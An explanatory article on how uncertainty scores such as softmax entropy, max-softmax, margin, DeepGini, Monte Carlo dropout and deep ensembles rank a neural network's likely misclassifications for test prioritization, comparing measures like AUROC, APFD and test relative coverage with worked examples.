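# Softmax entropy, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles as predictors of misclassification in neural network testing

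## What is an uncertainty score for, and how is its ranking of errors measured?

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs or film reviews, into a fixed list of classes. Its developers train it on examples whose correct classes, or labels, they already know. To test it on new data, they compare its answers with the correct labels, which people generally have to supply by hand. An uncertainty score is a number that a tester computes for an input without its label, and it should be higher when the network's answer is wrong. The tester has people label the new inputs in order, starting with the highest score. Software engineers call this test input prioritization.

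The practice exists because inputs are much easier to collect than to label. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of ImageNet, whose millions of pictures took more than 49,000 workers in 167 countries about nine years to label. In fields such as medical diagnosis, annotators need specialist knowledge, and several of them usually check the same label, as *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes. Unlabelled inputs arrive constantly in deployed systems, and automatic test generators produce more, according to *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022). Scoring these inputs is fast. Feng and colleagues ranked the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in 0.45 seconds.

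*Test Optimization in DNN Testing*, a survey of 90 papers by Hu, Guo and colleagues, defines the task formally. Given a trained network, an unlabelled test set and a labelling budget (the number of inputs that can be labelled), the tester must choose a subset of that size on which the network performs as badly as possible. Budgets can be small. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication study on language models for code, uses a budget of 200 inputs, in line with earlier work that weighed labelling cost against statistical reliability.

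Finding errors is a different task from estimating accuracy. A tester who labels the 200 inputs that seem most likely to be misclassified will normally find a higher error rate in that sample than the network has overall.

### The softmax output and the assumption behind the scores

Most of the scores start from the last step of the network. For each input, a classifier with C classes produces C raw numbers, or logits, z₁ to z_C. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

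p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

This vector is the softmax output. The network predicts the class with the largest value, and practitioners often read that value as the network's confidence. The simplest uncertainty score, max-softmax, is one minus the largest value. Softmax entropy and related scores summarise the same vector differently, while Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles use multiple such vectors for each input.

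All of these scores assume that a network is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is low. Feng and colleagues give a two-class example, in which a network that outputs (0.5, 0.5) is more likely to be wrong than one that outputs (0.9, 0.1). This assumption needs evidence because the softmax formula does not guarantee it. The values sum to one whether or not the input resembles anything in the training data. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) was an early and influential test. Across image, text and speech tasks, it found that correct answers tended to have a larger maximum softmax value than wrong ones. It also found that a digit classifier given random noise returned an average confidence of 91%.

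### Ranking and calibration

A score ranks well if misclassified inputs receive higher values than correctly classified ones. Calibration is a separate property. A calibrated network is right on, for example, 90% of the inputs on which its confidence is 90%. A tester with a fixed labelling budget needs only the ranking, because they can label inputs from the most uncertain down until the budget runs out.

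Suppose a network misclassifies two of ten test inputs, and sorting the inputs by max-softmax score puts those two at ranks 1 and 4.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right |
| Score | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
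| Score squared | 0.230 | 0.168 | 0.123 | 0.090 | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

If the original scores are read as probabilities of error, they add up to 2.11 expected errors, close to the two that occur. The squared scores add up to only about 0.70 expected errors. Squaring does not change the order of the inputs, however. The same is true of any strictly increasing function g, since s(a) > s(b) exactly when g(s(a)) > g(s(b)). Every measure that depends only on the order therefore has the same value for s and g(s). Pignet, Regniez and Klein (2025), in *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring*, accordingly treat all scores that order the inputs alike as one class. They point out that such a class contains infinitely many scores, only one of which is calibrated.

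Real networks can rank errors well and still be badly calibrated. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Hendrycks and Gimpel's network misclassified about 5% of the test images, with a misleadingly high average confidence of 80% on those errors. But its confidence was even higher on the correct images, and the max-softmax score ranked a random error as more uncertain than a random correct image 93% of the time.

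Recalibrating a network can change how its confidence scores rank inputs. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides all the logits by a constant before the softmax step. With two classes, this never changes the ranking by max-softmax score, but with three or more it can. For example, if one input has softmax output (0.55, 0.44, 0.01) and another has (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), the first has the lower confidence. Dividing the logits by two is equivalent to taking the square root of each softmax value and rescaling the results to sum to one. The top values become 0.49 and 0.46, so the second input now has the lower confidence. Whether such changes help has to be tested. Hu and colleagues describe a study of five calibration methods by Zhu and colleagues, in which existing scores detected errors less well after calibration.

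### Four ways to measure a ranking

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of errors above a score threshold against the share of correct inputs above it as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a random misclassified input scores higher than a random correct one, an interpretation Hendrycks and Gimpel also give. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The ten-input example has 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of one error and one correct input. The error at rank 1 scores higher than all eight correct inputs, and the error at rank 4 scores higher than six, so AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875.

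Pignet and colleagues give a theoretical reason to trust AUROC. They prove that, for two classes, a score reaches the highest possible AUROC if and only if it ranks inputs in the same order as their true probability of misclassification. Testers can't observe that probability for a single input, but they can compute AUROC from the scores and a record of which answers were right. The highest possible AUROC may be below 1 because some inputs are ambiguous, and no score can predict which of those the network will get wrong.

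When errors are rare, a score can have a high AUROC even if many of the inputs it ranks as most uncertain are classified correctly. With 5% errors, there are 19 correct inputs for every wrong one, so even a small share of correct inputs with high scores can take up much of the top of the ranking. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the fraction of flagged inputs that are errors. On CIFAR-10, that area was 43%, compared with 5% for a random order, while the AUROC was 93%.

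APFD, the average percentage of faults detected, comes from conventional software testing, where engineers use it to judge the order in which they run test cases. For N inputs of which M are misclassified, with the errors at positions o₁ to o_M in the list,

APFD = 1 − (o₁ + … + o_M) / (N × M) + 1 / (2N)

APFD equals the area under a curve that plots the share of errors found against the share of inputs labelled. In the example the errors are at positions 1 and 4, so APFD = 1 − 5/20 + 1/20 = 0.80. A random order gives 0.5 on average. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) reported values from 74.9% to 94.8% for scores based on confidence, Bayesian uncertainty and the distance of an input's internal activations from those of the training data.

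Weiss and Tonella count each misclassified input as one fault, as does most work on uncertainty scores. Aghababaeyan and colleagues, in *DeepGD* (2023), instead group misclassified inputs into clusters and count each cluster as one fault, so finding twenty near-identical mistakes counts the same as finding one.

Neither AUROC nor APFD depends on the labelling budget, and a tester who can afford 200 labels has little interest in the order of the inputs after the 200th. The obvious alternative is the share of all errors that the budget uncovers, but it says little at small budgets. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TestRank*, give the case of 10,000 inputs, 2,000 errors and a budget of 100. A perfect ranking finds 5% of the errors and a useless one finds none, so the whole scale runs from 0% to 5%. They proposed a measure that later papers call test relative coverage:

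test relative coverage = errors found / min(budget, total errors)

The denominator is the number of errors an ideal ranking would find with the same budget, so the best possible value is always 1. In the ten-input example, a budget of 2 finds one error and an ideal ranking would find two, so coverage is 0.5.

The value can fall and then rise as the budget grows. In the example it is 1 at a budget of one, 0.5 at budgets of two and three, and 1 from four onwards. Li, Li and colleagues saw this pattern in most of their curves, with the value starting to rise again where the budget equals the number of errors. To get a single figure, they average the value over budgets up to that point. *Toward Efficient Testing of Graph Neural Networks via Test Input Prioritization* (2025) also averages, using budgets from a tenth of the number of errors up to the full number.

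Test relative coverage can distinguish rankings that AUROC and APFD score the same. If the two errors in the example move to ranks 2 and 3, their positions still add up to 5, so AUROC stays at 0.875 and APFD at 0.80. But a tester who can label one input now finds no errors instead of one, and a tester who can label three finds two instead of one. The chance level of test relative coverage also depends on the network. When the budget is no larger than the number of errors, a random order scores the error rate on average, which is 0.2 in the example. For a CIFAR-10 network with about 70% accuracy, Li, Li and colleagues measured 30% for random selection. A coverage of 0.5 is therefore good on an accurate network but no better than chance on one that misclassifies half its inputs.

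The risk-coverage curve starts from the other end of the list, with the lowest scores. It suits a user who wants to accept the network's most confident answers and pass the rest to a person. Coverage here is the share of inputs on which the user accepts the network's answer, and is unrelated to test relative coverage. Risk is the error rate among the accepted answers. In the example, accepting the six inputs with the lowest scores gives coverage 0.6 and risk 0. Accepting a seventh brings in the error at rank 4 and raises risk to 1/7, or about 0.14. At full coverage, risk is 0.2, the network's error rate. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. Every curve ends at the network's own error rate, so this area depends on the network's accuracy as well as the quality of the ranking.

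### How the error rate enters APFD

The choice of measure depends on the research community as much as on the problem. Hu and colleagues found that 12 of 13 machine learning papers on error detection used receiver operating characteristics, but only two of 25 software engineering papers did. Many of the software engineering papers report APFD. Comparing the two literatures requires converting between the measures, and the conversion is exact.

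Consider the i-th error in the list, at position o_i. Of the o_i − 1 inputs ahead of it, i − 1 are errors, so o_i − i are correct inputs that stand above an error. Summing over all M errors gives the number of wrongly ordered pairs:

wrong pairs = (o₁ + … + o_M) − M(M + 1)/2

There are M(N − M) pairs altogether, and AUROC is one minus the share that are wrong. Hence

o₁ + … + o_M = M(N − M)(1 − AUROC) + M(M + 1)/2

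Put this sum into the definition of APFD and write e = M/N for the error rate. The terms in 1/(2N) cancel, which leaves APFD = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − AUROC) − e/2, or

APFD = 0.5 + (1 − e)(AUROC − 0.5)

For the ten inputs, 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.80, as before.

APFD therefore lies between AUROC and 0.5, and moves closer to 0.5 as the error rate grows. With an AUROC of 0.875, APFD is 0.87 at an error rate of 2%, 0.80 at 20% and 0.69 at 50%. Even a perfect ranking reaches only 1 − e/2, which is 0.80 at an error rate of 40%, the same APFD as the imperfect ranking of the ten inputs. Feng and colleagues warned that the maximum is usually well below 1, and rescaled APFD so that the worst possible order scores 0 and the best scores 1. By the formula above, this normalised APFD equals AUROC.

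The correction is large enough to matter in published results. Li, Chen and colleagues report the APFD of softmax entropy on several standard image sets, along with each network's accuracy. The last column of the table converts their figures.

| Test set | Error rate | APFD | AUROC from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 4.6% | 0.887 | 0.905 |
| ImageNet-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 11.2% | 0.862 | 0.908 |
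| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 7.5% | 0.839 | 0.867 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 19.7% | 0.778 | 0.846 |

Entropy's APFD is six points lower on CIFAR-10 than on Fashion-MNIST, but two-thirds of that gap comes from the CIFAR-10 network making more mistakes, and the AUROC gap is only two points. Its APFD is more than two points higher on SVHN than on ImageNet-100, but this difference disappears when APFD is converted to AUROC. The conversion can also reverse the order. In Weiss and Tonella's experiments, the max-softmax score had an APFD of 73.5% on IMDB film reviews and 70.8% on CIFAR-10. Combined with the reported accuracies of about 84% and 69%, these figures imply AUROCs of roughly 0.78 and 0.80.

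Hu and colleagues recommend both APFD and receiver operating characteristics as mature measures. That advice is sound when several scores rank the same test set for the same network, because the error rate is then constant and APFD and AUROC must order the scores identically. It fails when the test sets differ in difficulty, as a clean set and a corrupted one usually do. It can also fail when the networks differ. A deep ensemble that averages its members' outputs usually makes different mistakes from a single member, so part of any difference in APFD between the two may come from their accuracy.

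## How are softmax entropy and its relatives computed, and when do they rank inputs differently?

Softmax entropy, the max-softmax score, the margin score and DeepGini each reduce one softmax output to a single number. In their formulas, p₁ is the largest softmax value, p₂ the second largest and p_C the smallest.

| Score | Formula | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Max-softmax | 1 − p₁ | 1 − 1/C |
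| Margin | 1 − (p₁ − p₂) | 1 |
| DeepGini | 1 − (p₁² + … + p_C²) | 1 − 1/C |
| Softmax entropy | −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_C ln p_C) | ln C |

All four are close to 0 when the network gives nearly all the weight to one class. The entropy here uses natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat. Switching to base-2 logarithms gives bits and multiplies every value by about 1.44, but the ranking stays the same.

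Papers use different names and signs for these scores. Weiss and Tonella call the max-softmax score Vanilla Softmax and the margin score the prediction-confidence score. *MetaSel* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2025) defines the margin as p₁ − p₂, so a tester who uses that formula has to start with the inputs that have the smallest values.

Two of these ideas are older than deep learning. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes a 1990 neural network by LeCun and colleagues that rejected an input if the largest output was too small or the two largest outputs were too close together. Hendrycks and Gimpel made the max-softmax score the usual baseline for error detection in modern networks. They also tried the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the softmax output and the uniform distribution, which measures how far the output is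 from giving every class the same value. Its results correlated highly with those of the max-softmax score. This divergence equals ln C minus the entropy, so it ranks inputs in exactly the reverse order of entropy.

Feng and colleagues derived DeepGini from Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed a set is. They treat the softmax output as a bag of objects in which each class's share equals its softmax value. DeepGini is the chance that two objects drawn with replacement belong to different classes, which is one minus the sum of the squared softmax values. It is 0.5 for the output (0.5, 0.5) and 0.18 for (0.9, 0.1).

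Feng and colleagues support DeepGini with a theorem that its score has a single maximum, at the output that gives every class the same value. They acknowledge that entropy has this property too, and Weiss and Tonella show that max-softmax has it. The margin score does not, because it reaches 1 whenever the two largest values tie. The theorem concerns only the top of the scale, so it gives a tester little reason to choose one score over another. The worked example in the DeepGini paper doesn't give one either, because all four scores rank its four inputs in the same order: (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8).

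Feng and colleagues called entropy "almost equivalent" to DeepGini and preferred DeepGini partly because squares are simpler to compute than logarithms. The difference in computing time is negligible in practice. In Weiss and Tonella's timings, all four scores took the same one to three seconds per test set, and most of that time went to computing the network's softmax outputs.

### With two classes, all four rankings are identical

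With two classes, the softmax output is (1 − u, u), where u is the smaller value and lies between 0 and 1/2. Each score then depends on u alone:

- max-softmax = u
- margin = 1 − (1 − 2u) = 2u
- DeepGini = 1 − (1 − u)² − u² = 2u(1 − u)
- entropy = −u ln u − (1 − u) ln(1 − u)

The slopes of these functions are 1, 2, 2 − 4u and ln((1 − u)/u). All are positive when u is below 1/2, so every score rises strictly with u. The four scores therefore rank any set of inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC, APFD and test relative coverage.

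Two-class tasks cannot be used to determine which of the four scores is better. For example, in Weiss and Tonella's results on IMDB film reviews, which a network sorts into positive and negative, all four scores had an APFD of 73.52% on the original test set and 68.93% on a set that also contained corrupted reviews.

### With three or more classes, the rankings can differ

Consider two inputs to a three-class network.

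| Score | Input A: (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | Input B: (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 1.04 | 0.78 | A |
| DeepGini | 0.625 | 0.519 | A |
| Max-softmax | 0.50 | 0.51 | B |
| Margin | 0.75 | 1.00 | B |

For input B, the network gives one class a probability near zero and the other two nearly equal probabilities. For input A, one class has the highest probability, but none is close to zero. Entropy and DeepGini use all three values, so they reflect how widely the probability is spread in A. The max-softmax score uses only the largest value, and the margin score uses only the top two.

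The scores can also split three to one instead of into these pairs. An input with output (0.55, 0.44, 0.01) has a margin score of 0.89, higher than A's 0.75, but A is more uncertain by the other three scores.

DeepGini is usually much closer to max-softmax than to entropy. Write u again for 1 − p₁, the weight that the network gives to all classes except its favourite. Then

DeepGini = 2u − u² − (p₂² + … + p_C²)

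The sum in brackets is above zero and at most u², which it reaches when a single rival class holds all the remaining probability. DeepGini therefore lies between 2u − 2u² and 2u − u². At 90% confidence, that range is 0.18 to 0.19, however many classes there are. At 89%, DeepGini is at least 0.196, so it can never rank a 90% input as more uncertain than an 89% one. Among confident predictions, DeepGini and max-softmax can order two inputs differently only when their confidence is nearly equal. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) omits from its plots a score that ranks inputs exactly as DeepGini does, because its curves almost coincided with those of max-softmax.

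Entropy has no such limit. It splits into two parts:

entropy = −u ln u − (1 − u) ln(1 − u) + u × (entropy of how the remaining weight divides among the other classes)

The last part can be as large as u ln(C − 1), which grows with the number of classes. Suppose a 1,000-class network gives one photograph 0.9 for its top class and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the remaining 999. The entropy is 1.02. Another photograph gets 0.5 for each of two classes and almost nothing for the rest, so its entropy is 0.69. Ranking by entropy puts the 90% prediction first for labelling, while the other three scores put the tie first. Real outputs are rarely spread so evenly, but the example shows how much many small probabilities can raise an input's rank.

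### Chow's rejection rule and the case for max-softmax

If the softmax values were the true class probabilities, max-softmax would be the best possible score. The argument comes from C. K. Chow, who in 1957 and 1970 studied when a pattern recognition system should decline to answer. If an error has a loss of 1, the expected loss from answering is the probability of being wrong, and the system should refuse when that exceeds the loss from refusing. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state the rule in terms of the largest class probability, rejecting the input whenever it falls below a threshold.

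The same reasoning applies to a tester who can label only a limited number of inputs. Let r(x) be the true probability that the network is wrong on input x. The expected number of errors in a set of inputs is the sum of their r values, so the best 200 inputs to label are the 200 with the largest r. This holds for any number of inputs, so the best order is from the largest r to the smallest. If the softmax values are the true class probabilities, the network is right with probability p₁, so r(x) = 1 − p₁, which is the max-softmax score. No other score can then find more errors on average, though one may do so by luck on a particular test set.

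Franc and colleagues extend the result to three versions of the rejection problem. The first assigns a loss to each refusal, as Chow's did, the second caps the error rate among accepted answers, and the third sets the share of inputs that the system must answer. The optimal strategy has the same form in all three and depends only on how the inputs rank by expected risk. Franc and colleagues therefore call any score that preserves this ranking a "proper uncertainty score".

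DeepGini does not pass this test even when the softmax values are exactly right. It gives the chance of error for a network that picks each class at random with probability equal to its softmax value. A classifier instead picks the class with the largest value, so its chance of error is 1 − p₁.

How much the choice of score matters depends on the inputs. If the softmax values in the three-class example are true probabilities, the network is wrong on input A with probability 0.50 and on input B with probability 0.51. A tester who can label only one of them and picks A because it has higher entropy finds 0.01 fewer errors on average than one who picks B. In the 1,000-class example, the difference is 0.4, because entropy ranks an input with a 10% chance of error above one with a 50% chance.

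This argument assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when they contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. For example, if a network is overconfident about cats but not about dogs, a prediction of "cat" at 80% may be riskier than one of "dog" at 75%, and a single threshold on p₁ cannot account for this.

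### What entropy measures, and when it could help

Entropy measures how widely the softmax output spreads over all the classes. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely classes that would have the same entropy. This number is 2.8 for input A and 2.2 for input B. It is a reasonable measure of the network's uncertainty about the label, but a tester wants to know whether the network's top prediction is wrong.

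Hellman and Raviv proved that the probability of error, 1 − p₁, is never more than half the entropy in bits. Two equally likely classes reach this bound, with an entropy of 1 bit and an error probability of 0.5. For the 90% prediction with the long tail, the entropy is 1.47 bits, so the bound allows an error probability of up to 0.73, while the actual probability is 0.10. If the probabilities are right, low entropy therefore guarantees a low chance of error, but the chance of error can also be low when entropy is high.

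Entropy could still rank errors better than max-softmax on a real network, because real softmax values are not the true probabilities. For example, max-softmax gives the same score to the outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). If the network tends to overstate its top value and scatter the remaining weight on unfamiliar inputs, the second output is riskier, and entropy correctly ranks it first. If most errors are instead confusions between two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, the margin score does better. Which situation applies has to be tested, and may change with the data. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues kept DeepGini, max-softmax and margin as separate baselines because earlier studies had disagreed about which was best.

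Another reason to look beyond p₁ is that some mistakes can be worse than others, such as mistaking a tumour for healthy tissue rather than the reverse. In such cases, Franc and colleagues recommend using the expected loss of the network's answer, which weights each class's probability by how bad the corresponding mistake would be. Like entropy, this can use the whole softmax output, but entropy treats all classes alike.

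### How temperature changes the ranking

Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant T, flattens the softmax output when T is above 1 and sharpens it when T is below 1. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class never changes. A formula in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows why the ranking of inputs still can. Let g_j be the gap between the largest logit and the logit of another class j. Then the largest softmax value is

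p₁ = 1 / (1 + sum over the other classes of exp(−g_j / T))

With two classes, there is only one gap between the largest logit and the others, so the temperature T cannot change how inputs rank by confidence. With more classes, T determines how much each gap counts. The same source gives an example with two inputs, one with logits (−2, −3, −3) and gaps of 1 and 1, the other with logits (0, −0.1, −3) and gaps of 0.1 and 3. At T = 1, the first input is more confident, with a top softmax probability of 0.576 against 0.512. At T = 3 it is less confident, at 0.411 against 0.428. The order flips at a temperature of about 1.7.

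At very low temperatures, all four scores rank inputs by the gap between the two largest logits, because the other terms in the sum shrink much faster. Liang and colleagues proved this for max-softmax, entropy and their equivalent of DeepGini, and it also holds for the margin score. At very high temperatures, each softmax value is approximately (1/C)(1 + (z_i − average logit)/T). Substituting this into the four formulas gives the rankings in the right-hand column.

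| Score | Ranking as T approaches 0 | Ranking as T becomes very large |
|---|---|---|
| Max-softmax | gap between the top two logits | largest logit minus the average logit |
| Margin | gap between the top two logits | gap between the top two logits |
| DeepGini | gap between the top two logits | variance of the logits |
| Softmax entropy | gap between the top two logits | variance of the logits |

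In every case, a smaller value means a more uncertain input. Multiplying all the logits by a constant greater than 1 has the same effect as lowering the temperature, so a network with large logits already behaves approximately as in the left-hand column. The four scores may agree closely on such a network but differ on one with small logits.

Liang and colleagues showed that rescaling the logits can change how softmax scores rank inputs, using an artificial problem with four clouds of points in a plane, one per class. They multiplied the logits of the best possible linear classifier by 0.1, 1, 2 and 4. Its accuracy stayed the same, but the risk-coverage curves of all three softmax scores differed at each scale. They warn that a researcher could make a softmax score look better or worse just by rescaling the logits, and argue that no scale is the natural one.

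In their artificial problem, however, each cloud is a normal distribution with variance 0.15, and the logits measure how well a point lines up with each cloud's centre. Bayes' rule then implies that multiplying the logits by 1/0.15, or about 6.7, turns the softmax values into the true class probabilities. At that scale Chow's argument applies and no score can beat max-softmax, but all four tested scales were lower. In a real network, no single scale is guaranteed to give the true probabilities, since different inputs may need different corrections, but the example shows why tuning the temperature might help.

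Liang and colleagues prefer to avoid the problem by using the gap between the top two logits, without a softmax, because rescaling the logits does not change how the gap ranks inputs. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023), Cattelan and Silva keep the softmax. Practitioners usually choose the T that gives the best calibration, but Cattelan and Silva try a range of values on labelled held-out data and keep the one that gives the best area under the risk-coverage curve. Developers can often reuse the validation set from training for this.

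The evidence that temperature scaling improves error ranking is mixed, and the reported gains are small. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) note that Cattelan and Silva, and separately Galil and colleagues, measured small improvements. Rabanser and Papernot also tested temperature scaling on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, using three networks of different sizes with five training runs each. Calibration improved consistently, but the distance from a perfect ranking hardly changed.

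A badly chosen temperature can worsen the ranking. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports an experiment on ten networks trained with predictive coding, an alternative to backpropagation. Raising T from 1 to about 15 lowered the average AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.841 to 0.789. Most of the drop occurred between T = 1 and T = 10, and the curve then levelled off, as expected if the ranking becomes fixed at high temperatures. The experiment used this temperature to study the effect of logit scale, not to improve the ranking, and temperatures chosen for calibration are normally much closer to 1.

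A large change in temperature can reorder many pairs of inputs, because two inputs change places if their order flips anywhere between the old temperature and the new one. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* claims that temperature can usefully reorder only a "vanishingly small subset" of inputs, but it counts only inputs whose confidence is exactly equal at the new temperature. The five-point AUROC loss at T = 15 could not have come from a handful of inputs. For the mild temperatures that calibration usually produces, the CIFAR-100 results suggest that the practical effect is small.

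## What do Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles measure that one softmax output does not?

Inputs that are hard for different reasons can produce the same softmax output. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 4, where only the writer knows which, and a 4 written as a Roman numeral, which most people can read but a network trained only on Arabic numerals cannot. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. More training data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. If a network splits its softmax output evenly between two classes for both images, no score computed from that output can tell them apart.

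A single network can also be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. Gal and Ghahramani's *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) sketches a two-class problem in which a function fits the training points well and keeps rising beyond them. Far from the data, its value is so large that the softmax turns it into a probability of 1. Other functions that fit the same points could have quite different values there, and averaging over them would lower the confidence. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles both approximate this average with several networks.

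### How each method produces a set of outputs

Dropout is a training technique that reduces overfitting. At each training step, the software sets a random selection of the network's units to zero. Developers normally switch dropout off after training and scale the weights to compensate for the additional active units. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on. For one test input, Monte Carlo dropout works as follows:

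1. Choose at random which units to set to zero, at the same rate as in training.
2. Run the input through the thinned network and record the softmax output.
3. Repeat with new random choices until there are T outputs, p⁽¹⁾ to p⁽ᵀ⁾.
4. Average them, class by class, to get the mean output p̄.

Monte Carlo dropout does not change the trained weights, so it works on existing networks trained with dropout. The dropout rate is a design choice. Gal and Ghahramani used 0.1 or 0.2 in an experiment on atmospheric carbon dioxide records. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, 2017) used 0.25 and 0.5 in different layers of a small digit classifier.

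The ordinary network scales its weights to approximate the mean of the dropout passes in a single pass, so its prediction and the mean prediction can be different classes for the same input.

A deep ensemble consists of M networks with the same architecture and separate weights. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend M = 5 as a default in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They train every network on the whole training set, varying only the random starting weights and the random order of the examples. This is enough to produce different networks because training can reach many different solutions depending on where it starts. The ensemble's prediction is the unweighted average of its members' softmax outputs.

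Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried bagging, an older method that trains each ensemble member on a random resample of the data. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and bagging made the results worse. They recommend a training loss that rewards accurate probabilities, as the usual cross-entropy loss does. An optional step also trains each member on inputs slightly altered to increase its loss, so that its outputs change more smoothly.

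### Are the outputs samples from a distribution over networks?

Bayesian statistics offers a reason to trust these sets of outputs. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over all possible settings of the network's weights, and updates it with the training data:

posterior(weights) ∝ prior(weights) × probability of the training labels given those weights

The ideal prediction for a new input is the average softmax output over all networks, weighted by the posterior. When many networks are plausible given the training data, they can give different predictions for that input, and the spread of those predictions measures the uncertainty that the data leave unresolved. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a modern network, so practitioners average the outputs of a few networks drawn from an approximate posterior.

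Gal and Ghahramani argue that dropout supplies such draws. Randomly dropping units defines a family of distributions over the network's weights. They show that ordinary dropout training finds the member of this family closest, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model of functions. On this view, each dropout pass uses weights sampled from an approximate posterior.

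Critics object that the data do not determine how much randomness dropout adds. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that duplicating the training set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because the training loss is an average over examples and the developer sets the dropout rate by hand. A true posterior would narrow with more data. Osband and colleagues call their lemma "somewhat contrived", and it assumes that the penalty on large weights stays fixed. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, that penalty should halve when the data double, so the trained weights would change but the dropout rate would not. Later work tunes the rate on the data, which weakens the objection without removing it. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues similarly find it more plausible to regard dropout as an ensemble of networks that share weights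 than as an approximate posterior, particularly when nobody has tuned the rate on the training data.

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, criticise the shape of the distribution that dropout produces over possible models. They fitted a linear model with ten weights and randomly dropped individual weights, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible models. None was the true model, so dropout gave the true model zero probability, while approximations based on bell-shaped distributions did not. This test is harsh, because any finite set of networks, including a deep ensemble, would almost certainly fail it too. Their other criticism, which matters more for disagreement scores, is that the models' positions depend only on which weights are missing, so the spread among them is partly a product of the method's design and may have little to do with real uncertainty.

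Experiments on regression tasks, where the network predicts a number instead of a class, give conflicting evidence about how serious this is. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, trained small networks on points from a known curve, with a gap in the middle. Two Bayesian benchmarks became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, as they should, but the spread of the dropout passes stayed about the same everywhere. When they combined dropout networks from several random starts, the uncertainty did grow in the empty regions, because separately trained networks differed most there. This suggests that independent training captures uncertainty that dropout alone can miss. However, Gal and Ghahramani had found that dropout did show uncertainty at a point far beyond their carbon dioxide data. Their networks had four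 or five hidden layers of 1,024 units, while Djupskås and colleagues used two layers of 32, so the effect may depend on the network. Djupskås and colleagues advise caution and more experiments, not abandoning the method.

Researchers disagree about whether the separately trained networks in a deep ensemble represent a posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented the method as a non-Bayesian alternative, because Bayesian averaging assumes that one network is right and averages over the uncertainty about which, whereas an ensemble combines networks to get a better model. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020), Wilson and Izmailov argue that a deep ensemble approximates the Bayesian average well, because its members come from different regions of the weight space, while many nominally Bayesian methods explore only one. *Resource-Efficient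 and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) also treats the members' outputs as approximate posterior samples.

However, the members are not proper samples from the posterior. *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022) describes them as separate peaks of the posterior, which training finds by optimization rather than sampling. Two members may end up at the same peak, and the average gives equal weight to peaks with very different probabilities, as *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) notes. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) adds that ordinary training lacks the random noise needed to sample from the true posterior. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, place both approaches in one mathematical framework. According to Loaiza-Ganem,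 Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, that analysis implies ensembles are Bayesian only if their members train together with an explicit term that encourages diversity.

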